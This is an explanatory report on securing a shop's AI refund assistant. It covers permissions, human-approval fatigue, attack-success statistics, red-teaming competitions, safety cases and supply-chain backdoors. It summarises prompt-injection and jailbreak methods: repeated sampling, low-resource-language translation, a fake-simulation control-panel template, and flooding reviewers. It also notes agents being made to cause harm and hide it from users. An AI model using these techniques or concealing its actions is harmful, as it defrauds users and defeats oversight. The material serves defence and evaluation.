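Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that the task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes this as authority that is minimal, just-in-time and explicitly conferred. The rule is easy to follow for the shop's web form, which reads one order at a time and sends one payment request. The programmer knew what the form needed before it went live, so a database administrator could grant exactly those permissions. Someone who breaks into the form then can't reach the staff payroll.

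Nobody can list in advance all the access a shop's AI assistant will need, because its steps depend on what customers write. One complaint may require the delivery record, another the product manual, and another an email to the courier. If the shop grants only the access that most cases need, the assistant will fail on the unusual ones, which are the main reason to have an assistant as well as a form.

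*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general. Agents are useful because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent can by default call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling it. Employers make a similar mistake with staff, who often keep access from previous roles, but anyone who can email the assistant can try to make it use access it doesn't need.

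A developer can instead grant access to tools one step at a time. In an example from *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), an agent calculates a total and then emails the result, and it can use only the calculator during the calculation. This requires a plan made in advance. For less predictable tasks, *Progent* (2025) has a language model draft the permissions from the user's request. In the shop's case, however, the person making the request may be an attacker, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than anyone intended.

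The shop can also restrict what each tool accepts and returns. The order lookup could show only the last four digits of a customer's card, and the payment tool could send money only to the card used for the order. These restrictions inconvenience few honest customers, mainly those whose card has expired.

### Reach, actions and autonomy

An owner can separately adjust what an agent can access, what it can do, and how far it goes before a person checks. For example, one assistant might read every customer's record but only draft replies, while another sees a single order but can refund any amount. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

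Reach limits how much information an attacker could obtain. The permitted actions limit the size of each loss, and autonomy determines how often the loss can recur before someone notices. For payments, this gives a simple upper limit:

largest loss = largest payment × number of payments before a check

If a shop's AI assistant can pay £1,000 at a time and makes 50 payments before a clerk checks them, the shop could lose £50,000. The shop could reduce this to £5,000 either by lowering the payment limit to £100 or by checking after every five payments. The lower limit delays customers with expensive orders, while the extra checks take up staff time.

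### Rules that limit a deceived agent

David C estimates the impact of a prompt injection by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads would prevent that outcome but, as noted, would also block every refund.

The same principle is less restrictive when it applies only to data. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and three colleagues. They recommend limiting each lookup to records the user could see through the normal application. The assistant could then show customers only their own orders, whatever an email contained. It would be less useful for legitimate requests that involve two accounts,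 such as returning a present that a friend bought.

Another approach restricts combinations of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) imagines an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, searches old ones and sends replies. Meta's rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
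- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing state or communicating externally

The email assistant has all three. It could comply by drafting replies for its owner to send, but this would save less time. If an agent needs all three, it should work under supervision such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

Rittenhouse and Johnson similarly advise against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent. Meta's wording suits the refund shop better. An assistant that read emails and paid refunds without seeing private data would satisfy Rittenhouse and Johnson's version but could still pay a fraudster. It would need supervision under Meta's rule, because the payment account is a sensitive system and a refund changes its state. The "Safe" label that Meta's diagram gives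 to any two properties is too strong, because Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most damaging consequences of prompt injection, not all of them.

Rittenhouse and Johnson put most weight on a default-deny policy check, which is ordinary software that refuses every tool call unless a written rule permits it. CaMeL's interpreter includes an elaborate check of this kind. The shop's rule might permit a refund only if:

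- the order belongs to the sender's account
- the shop has not already refunded it
- the amount is no more than the price paid, up to £100
- the money goes back to the original card

The check would block the payment if an email persuaded the model to send £400 to a new card. It would not stop an email that falsely reports a broken mug, because the claim meets all four conditions. It would also block an extra £10 as an apology, even where a sensible clerk would offer it.

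*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes writing the rules as an unsolved problem, even where the technology for enforcing them exists. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that one rule could cover a whole category. When a simulated rule banned a category, the system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Yan concluded that the classifier was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A shop with five tools can label them by hand instead, but this is much harder for a company with hundreds.

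### The five-country guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand give stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. Under this advice, the shop could probably use an assistant that only answered questions about its published returns policy, but probably not the refund assistant as it stands, because it handles money and home addresses.

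In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. In another scenario, a customer support agent keeps using permission decisions stored at start-up, which helps an attacker move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

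The agencies recommend checking each request when the agent makes it, replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends, and isolating agents from each other. Network administrators already use these measures against stolen accounts. The measures take engineering work and may slow each action a little, but they don't prevent the agent from doing anything its owner wants it to do.

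Limiting autonomy involves more of a sacrifice. The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. This is sensible because an email that causes a model to misjudge a refund could also cause it to misjudge whether the refund needs approval. They recommend starting with narrow access, widening it as evaluations allow, and withdrawing it after failures. Until standards and testing mature, they would put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

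The guidance is less consistent about high-stakes actions. It restricts agents to low-risk tasks, but also recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. Agreement between agents adds little protection if they run on the same model, so the human reviewer has to catch what they all miss.

### How human approval wears out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They did reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them, though a plan gives them more to disagree with.

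In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might be more careful.

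Many users turn off an agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

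People also ignored permission requests before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. It adds that with agents, the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A clerk who sees a request to refund £30 for a broken mug can't tell from the request whether the mug is broken.

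Reducing the number of requests may not be enough. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these unwanted actions. Another group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6 per cent of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that the remaining requests were safe. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended.

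Past approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that the practitioners' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because an agent that learned from a tired user would make the user's lapses permanent.

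*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. It also reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out. For example, a fraudster might flood the queue with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers, tracking how their acceptance rates change as they tire, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approvals. The system's owner could also insert simulated fraudulent requests to measure how many the reviewers catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

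Anthropic lets a classifier do most of the reviewing. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six of those it allowed, so having them review everything as well would have added almost nothing. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and used it to justify making the classifier the default. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

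### Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day

Suppose the refund assistant handles 1,000 refunds a day, 5 per cent of them above £100, and the most expensive item costs £1,000. A fraudster has found an email that always persuades the assistant, and can make ten requests from one account before the shop checks its books in the evening. The payment tool has no other limits, but the shop blocks the account as soon as a clerk spots a fraudulent request.

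If clerks review every refund, they spend one minute on each and catch 20 per cent of the fraudulent ones they see. If they review only the 50 above £100, they spend five minutes on each and catch 90 per cent. These figures are invented. The table assumes that the fraudster chooses the most profitable mix of requests.

| Rule | Staff time per day | Largest loss if clerks catch every fraud they see | Average loss at the assumed catch rates |
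|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refund | 16.7 hours | £0 | £3,570 |
| Review refunds above £100 | 4.2 hours | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Review refunds above £100, and any that take a customer's unreviewed total above £100 that day | Slightly over 4.2 hours | £100 | £210 |

If the clerks missed every fraud, one sender could take £10,000 under any of these rules. Reviewing everything is the safest rule if the clerks are perfect, but it has the largest average loss at the assumed catch rates. It beats a simple £100 cap only if the hurried clerks catch more than about half of the fraudulent requests. It also makes 950 customers a day wait for approval of small refunds.

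The fraudster can get around the cap by making ten requests for £100 each. Employees get around conventional spending limits in the same way, by splitting one purchase into several invoices. A daily limit per customer mostly prevents repeated requests, but a fraudster with ten accounts could still take £1,000 without review. The shop could also limit its total unreviewed refunds, although this would delay honest customers when many request refunds at once, such as after a shipment of mugs arrives broken.

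### Deciding not to deploy

The shop can probably tolerate an average loss of £210 from each such fraudster. A hospital would find it much harder to set a tolerable limit for an agent that could change prescriptions, since a single wrong dose can kill. David C's advice that some systems may not be a good use for language models applies most clearly to cases like this, where the owner cannot limit or reverse the harm.

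Waiting also has drawbacks. In *The AI Security Zugzwang*, Alevizos (2025) compares the situation of security chiefs to a chess position in which every move makes things worse. Alevizos argues that they cannot simply keep things as they are, because competitors adopt AI, attackers improve, and staff use unapproved tools. The paper cites a survey of 53 security chiefs who reported feeling forced to adopt AI, either to compete or to satisfy their executives.

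Alevizos applies this argument to an anonymous company that was considering Microsoft Copilot. Sensitive data was scattered across its shared sites, and its security team couldn't monitor what staff typed into AI tools. However, 40 per cent of its developers were already using unauthorised coding assistants. According to Alevizos's decision procedure, the company should deploy Copilot quickly while building the missing controls. Alevizos doesn't report whether fast deployment led to fewer leaks than a delay would have.

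The 40 per cent figure is the strongest part of the argument, because it shows that refusing an official tool may leave a company with AI use it can't see. Help Net Security also cites IBM research in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per breach on average, though these organisations may also have been less careful in other ways. The claim that a company's security always gets worse while it waits is less convincing. In Anthropic's tests, attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, so a company that waited could start with a safer model.

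Alevizos and the five countries' agencies disagree most about starting small. The agencies recommend it, whereas Alevizos warns that restricting AI can create a false sense of security while unauthorised use grows. Which advice is better depends largely on whether people can get around the restriction. Developers can install a coding assistant themselves, so a ban may only hide its use. Customers, by contrast, can't connect their own AI model to the shop's payment account. If the shop postpones automatic refunds, it pays for more clerks and customers wait longer, but the web form still works.

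The shop's clerks might still paste customers' emails into a public chatbot to help them write replies. The shop could therefore provide an approved assistant that drafts replies and leaves payments to the clerks. If that goes well, the shop could later allow automatic refunds of up to £20. A few months of honest emails wouldn't justify this change, because the shop would learn little from them about how the assistant behaves under attack.

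## Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed

To find out how the assistant behaves under attack, the shop has to attack it or pay someone else to. The results would give the shop some evidence for the likelihood of a successful attack, which it has so far had to guess in its expected-loss calculations. Security staff already find this likelihood hard to estimate for ordinary software, and it is harder to estimate for a language model.

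### How security staff estimate likelihood

For widely used software, staff start by checking whether any published flaws affect their version and whether attackers are already using them. CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses past data to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

No such data exist for code the shop wrote itself, so the shop might hire a penetration tester, who tries to break in with the owner's permission. A good finding lists steps that get money out of the web form every time. Once the programmer adds the missing check, the tester repeats the steps to confirm that they no longer work.

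None of this produces a reliable annual probability. Severity scores depend partly on judgement, as the two scores for EchoLeak showed. Exploitation data describe attackers in general, not the few who might target one shop. Companies rarely publish what a breach cost them, so estimates of losses are hard to check. The shop's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of fraud through its form was much less certain than an insurer's figure for house fires. But the tester could at least show that the flaw existed and, later, that it was gone.

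### Repeated attempts and clean tests

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so a malicious email that fails once may succeed when sent again. Some conventional attacks are also unreliable, such as those that need two programs to act in the right order, but unreliability is normal for attacks on language models.

Testing a request only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the same request is repeated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old model, without a jailbreak. The model refused all 50. They then sent each request 100 times without changing a word. The model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the strictest evaluator they used in that experiment.

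If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 per cent, each attempt fails 99 per cent of the time, and 100 attempts all fail about 37 per cent of the time. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
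|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

Websites have the same problem with passwords, so they limit the number of guesses. The shop could block an account after several suspicious emails, but this would sometimes block an honest customer who has written five times about a missing parcel. A fraudster could also get around the block by opening more accounts.

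Testers can also draw a conclusion from attacks that all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent tests produce no success is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If no attack succeeded in 3,000 tests, the shop could say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. At that rate, however, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the shop would need a success rate of about 0.001 per cent, which would take about 300,000 tests without a successful attack to demonstrate.

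Even that many tests would cover very little of what a customer could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens, and real emails are much longer. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but gibberish sometimes works as an attack. The web form, by contrast, has a few fields with known formats, so a tester can try every kind of wrong value in each.

### Why the formulas fail against real attackers

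The first formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a case where this is untrue. CAISI staff tried to make an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate across the tasks was 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would be practically certain to succeed.

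The likely reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has only a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, however easy the other tasks are. The average also leaves out how much damage each attack would do. CAISI found that stealing the files rarely worked but would be very harmful, whereas getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and harmful. The shop should estimate likelihood and impact separately for each thing an attacker might want, such as a £30 refund or a list of customers' addresses.

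Estimating a separate success rate for each task helps, but it can lead to the opposite mistake. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and used the results to predict how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. When they put each request's measured success rate into the formula, the predictions were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and nearly always too low. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its measured rate is zero, so the formula predicts that the request will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent fails all 100 attempts about 61 per cent of the time, and succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts over 99 per cent of the time.

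Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by assuming that the requests' success rates follow a smooth curve (a beta distribution), so that a request with no successes so far can still have a small chance. Under this assumption,

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

where α is a number fitted to the results. For example, if 40 per cent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16 per cent will remain unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues also found that a method's success on the first attempt is a poor guide to its success over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals worked less often at first than a specially trained attack program, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

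Their method still assumes that the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt, but a fraudster can read the assistant's refusals and write a better email. Suppose his first email has a 1 per cent chance of success, and he learns enough from each failure to double the chance next time. The chance that at least one of his first six emails succeeds is then 51 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if he learns nothing.

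A clean set of tests has a similar weakness, because the 3/n limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the tests. If the shop tests 3,000 emails from a published collection, it learns how often emails of that sort succeed, but a fraudster who studies the assistant isn't picking emails from that collection. Conventional testers know this problem from fuzzing, in which they feed a program large numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing finds many flaws, but testers don't treat a clean run as an estimate of a skilled attacker's chances.

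CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are developed for a particular model. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it tested resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest older attack succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on office tasks that they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the simulated banking, travel and messaging tasks, so attackers may not need to practise on the exact system they want to attack. The model dates from 2024, but Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for most of the defences they tested a year later.

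### What a single success rate leaves out

If a supplier tells the shop that "attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time", the shop still needs to know what the figure measures. It could be the share of individual attempts that succeed, or the share of malicious goals that an attacker achieves at least once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which the newer method scored 89 per cent and the older one 31 per cent. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request for the newer method and picked the most promising, but had generated only one for the older method. A request with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

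Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2-7B 160 supposedly harmful questions without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness setting raised. The model answered 83 per cent of them at least once. In an earlier study of the same questions, the best elaborate jailbreak succeeded on 88 per cent. The two figures come from different evaluators, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of elaborate jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

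The evaluator that decides whether an attack succeeded can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An evaluator that checked only for common refusal phrases counted 96.0 per cent of these attacks as successful. Another, which used a language model to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted 2.7 per cent. In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers examined, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English.

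The questions may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten questions whose answers were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them.

Attacks on the refund assistant are easier to judge because the shop can check whether money left its account, but it still has to decide whether one payment counts as success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attacks that work at least once from those that work every time, and proposes measuring the second kind to find out how reliable an attack is. If an email works half the time, five attempts have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding every time. The fraudster cares about the first figure, while the second is more relevant to a supplier's engineer trying to reproduce a report.

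In conventional security, companies run phishing tests by sending their own staff fake emails and counting the clicks. A low click rate may mean that staff are careful or that the email was unconvincing. Similarly, the success rate of attacks on an AI system is useful only with a description of the attackers, including how many attempts they made, what they could see, and whether they could adapt.

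### Public red-teaming competitions

Red-teaming means imitating an attacker to find weaknesses. The largest published red-teaming tests of AI agents are public competitions run by Gray Swan, in which anyone can try to break a simulated agent for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one.

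| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About four weeks | Three weeks |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| What counted as success | Making the agent break its rules | Making the agent do harm and, in most scenarios, hide this from its user |

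The models, tasks and definitions of success all differed, so the similar success rates don't show that agents failed to improve. Even within the 2025 competition, the rate depends on what is counted. The paper's own rate, based on user sessions instead of attempts, averaged 12.7 per cent. It was 5.7 per cent when participants attacked through the chat and 27.1 per cent when they planted instructions in outside data.

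Participants in 2025 got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of effective attacks.

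In the later competition, success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lower rate, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked. However, some of the later successes came from reusing an effective attack in a new scenario, and don't represent a new weakness.

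An average over hundreds of participants also understates what the best attackers can do. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, telling the model that it was inside a simulation and giving it a fake control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of attempts to find an attack on a robust model, but only one or two more to repeat it.

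The success rates may also be too high because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A fraudster who emails the shop would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. On the other hand, a fraudster can exchange several emails with the assistant, which participants couldn't do. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested.

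CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions mainly as a supplement to fixed tests, since people invent attacks that no existing list contains. The results can also help buyers choose between models. Robustness differed widely between models of similar general ability, so they can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant to attack.

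### Penetration tests and AI red-teaming

If the shop hires testers for both of its refund systems, it will receive two rather different reports.

| | Penetration test of the web form | Red-teaming of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What a finding shows | These steps get a payment out, normally every time. | This email got a payment out in, for example, 6 of 20 attempts. |
| How to confirm a repair | Repeat the steps. | Repeat the email many times, then try new versions of it. |
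| What a clean result shows | Testers with this skill and this much time found no way in. | The same, plus a limit on the success rate for attacks chosen in the same way. |
| What makes the result out of date | A change to the form or its server, or the discovery of a new flaw in the software | The same, plus a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it reads, or the invention of a new attack |

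Neither kind of test can certify that a system is secure. A penetration test also goes out of date, which is why the card industry's rules require one at least once a year and after any significant change. If nobody changes the form, last month's attack steps will give the same result today. But the assistant can behave differently if its supplier updated the model overnight, and the shop may not know about the update.

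Both kinds of test are better at proving that a weakness exists than at measuring how often attackers will exploit it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming is valuable for finding examples of bad behaviour, even when its success rates are meaningless. If one email persuades the assistant to pay out £400, the shop knows it needs a payment limit, whatever the success rate.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the same teams should test both the AI components and the ordinary software around them. In a review they cite, none of the 69 papers on conventional red-teaming reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red-teaming reported scanning for or exploiting flaws in ordinary software. Teams may do more than they publish, but the gap matters because attackers will use whichever route is easiest. A tester who only writes persuasive emails to the shop's assistant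 could miss a payment interface that anyone can reach without a password.

People who favour separate teams think conventional methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Their case is stronger where the harm has little to do with the network. To test whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, a developer needs chemists more than it needs firewall experts. A combined team makes more sense for the refund assistant, and conventional testers could contribute their habit of agreeing in advance what they may attack and which attacker they are imitating.

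### Testing, release dates and model updates

More testing delays a release, although automated tests delay it less than human ones. If each simulated email costs 5p in computing, 3,000 tests for each of 40 scenarios cost £6,000, and the shop can run them in parallel overnight. Skilled people take much longer. The two competitions lasted three and four weeks, not counting the time needed to design the scenarios or analyse the results.

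Suppose the supplier releases a new model every two months, and a human test takes three weeks. The shop can keep using the older model while it tests the new one, or switch at once and use an untested model for those three weeks. Switching at once can be safer, because the new model may resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which keeps earlier test results relevant but leaves that version's weaknesses in place.

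Smaller changes can matter too. In the same replay, 30 per cent of attacks worked on the model Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering, and 35 per cent when it didn't. A supplier might switch off reasoning to make replies faster, without renaming the model. The shop could run a few hours of automated tests after every change it knows of, repeat them weekly in case it missed one, and keep the human testers for new models and new tools.

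The automated tests can use a fixed list of attacks or a program that adapts its attacks to the system. A fixed list allows fair comparison because every model faces the same attacks, so a drop in the success rate indicates an improvement. But developers can train on a public list, and attackers switch to attacks that aren't on it. Adaptive tests are more like real attacks, but they subject each model to different attacks, and one model may score worse only by chance or because the program attacking it had more computing power.

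Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing every attacker the same amount of effort. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker gets up to ten rounds to refine its attack against each defence, and sees the agent's responses after each round. *Indirect Prompt Injections* combines fixed and adaptive tests. It starts with an existing attack and tries harder ones if that fails, ending with ten rounds of adaptation to the particular defence. This saves computing because the most demanding stage runs only when the earlier ones have failed. But ten rounds is few compared with what a persistent fraudster could attempt, so a system that passes has only met a minimum standard.

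### Safety cases

If no single test can settle whether a system is safe enough, its owner can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Setting these out separately lets a reviewer accept the test results but reject the conclusion the owner draws from them.

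Aircraft engineers start from a detailed specification, list the ways each part could fail, work out the consequences, and show that the design deals with them. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this is harder for AI. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so nobody can write a complete list of failures in advance. There is often no correct answer to test against, so owners fall back on claims such as "no worse than the system it replaces", even though nobody may have shown that the old system was safe. Suppliers can also change a model after the owner has finished the safety case.

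Deliberate attacks also make it harder to estimate how often two defences will fail together. If two independent safety devices each fail once in 1,000 uses, both should fail once in a million. Multiplying the failure rates is wrong for a model and its filter, because both may fail on the same email. Conventional security has the same problem, for example when one stolen password opens two systems, so safety cases that work for parts that fail from wear have never transferred easily to deliberate attacks.

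Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates, and safety cases that owners update as new test results arrive. They suggest that a government body or accredited third party check each case. This is important because the company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product. Templates make missing evidence easier to notice, but they can't provide a trustworthy estimate of how often an adaptive attacker will succeed.

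The shop's most important claim need not depend on such an estimate. It could claim that no account can receive more than £100 a day without a clerk's approval. The evidence would be a few lines of code in the payment tool, and the claim would hold even if every attack on the model succeeded. A claim that fraudsters will rarely persuade the assistant would rest on red-team results, which may no longer hold after the next model update. Even with the limit, the shop would have to estimate how many accounts a fraudster could open and how often clerks approve bad requests, but it can measure both without knowing how the model works. The hospital has no such limit for its prescribing agent, so its safety case would have to rely much more on the attack success rate.

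## Training data, model weights and suppliers

Even thorough tests can miss a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the attacker's trigger phrase is unlikely to type it. A buyer therefore also needs to know where a model and its training data came from. Conventional IT has well-tried ways of checking where software came from, but they work much better for a file of weights than for the data used to train the model.

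### Inventories, signatures and rollback

Most programs consist largely of components other people wrote. The shop's web form might use 40, such as a library for reading dates and another for connecting to the bank. Security staff keep an inventory of these components, install only releases that the publisher has signed, vet the suppliers, and keep the previous version in case they need to restore it.

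The inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) describes as an ingredients list for software. Such lists proved useful in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small logging component inside thousands of products. Companies with good inventories could look up which of their programs contained it, while the rest had to search.

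To sign a release, the publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Customers check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the file is harmless. Attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, which makes network management software, added malicious code to its updates before the company signed them, so the signatures were valid. Up to 18,000 customers installed these updates in 2020.

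| Practice | Training data | Downloaded weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Can name the datasets, but not what each document taught the model | Can identify the exact file and the earlier models it derives from | Depends on what the supplier discloses |
| Signature | Shows that a dataset hasn't changed since someone compiled it, not that its contents are honest | Shows who released the weights and that they are unaltered, not that the training data was clean | The customer receives no file to check |
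| Vetted supplier | Practical for licensed collections, but not for millions of website authors | The buyer can vet the developer, but can rarely inspect its data | The customer relies on this for most of its assurance |
| Rollback | The developer has to retrain on an earlier dataset | The buyer reloads the old file | Works only while the supplier keeps the old version running |

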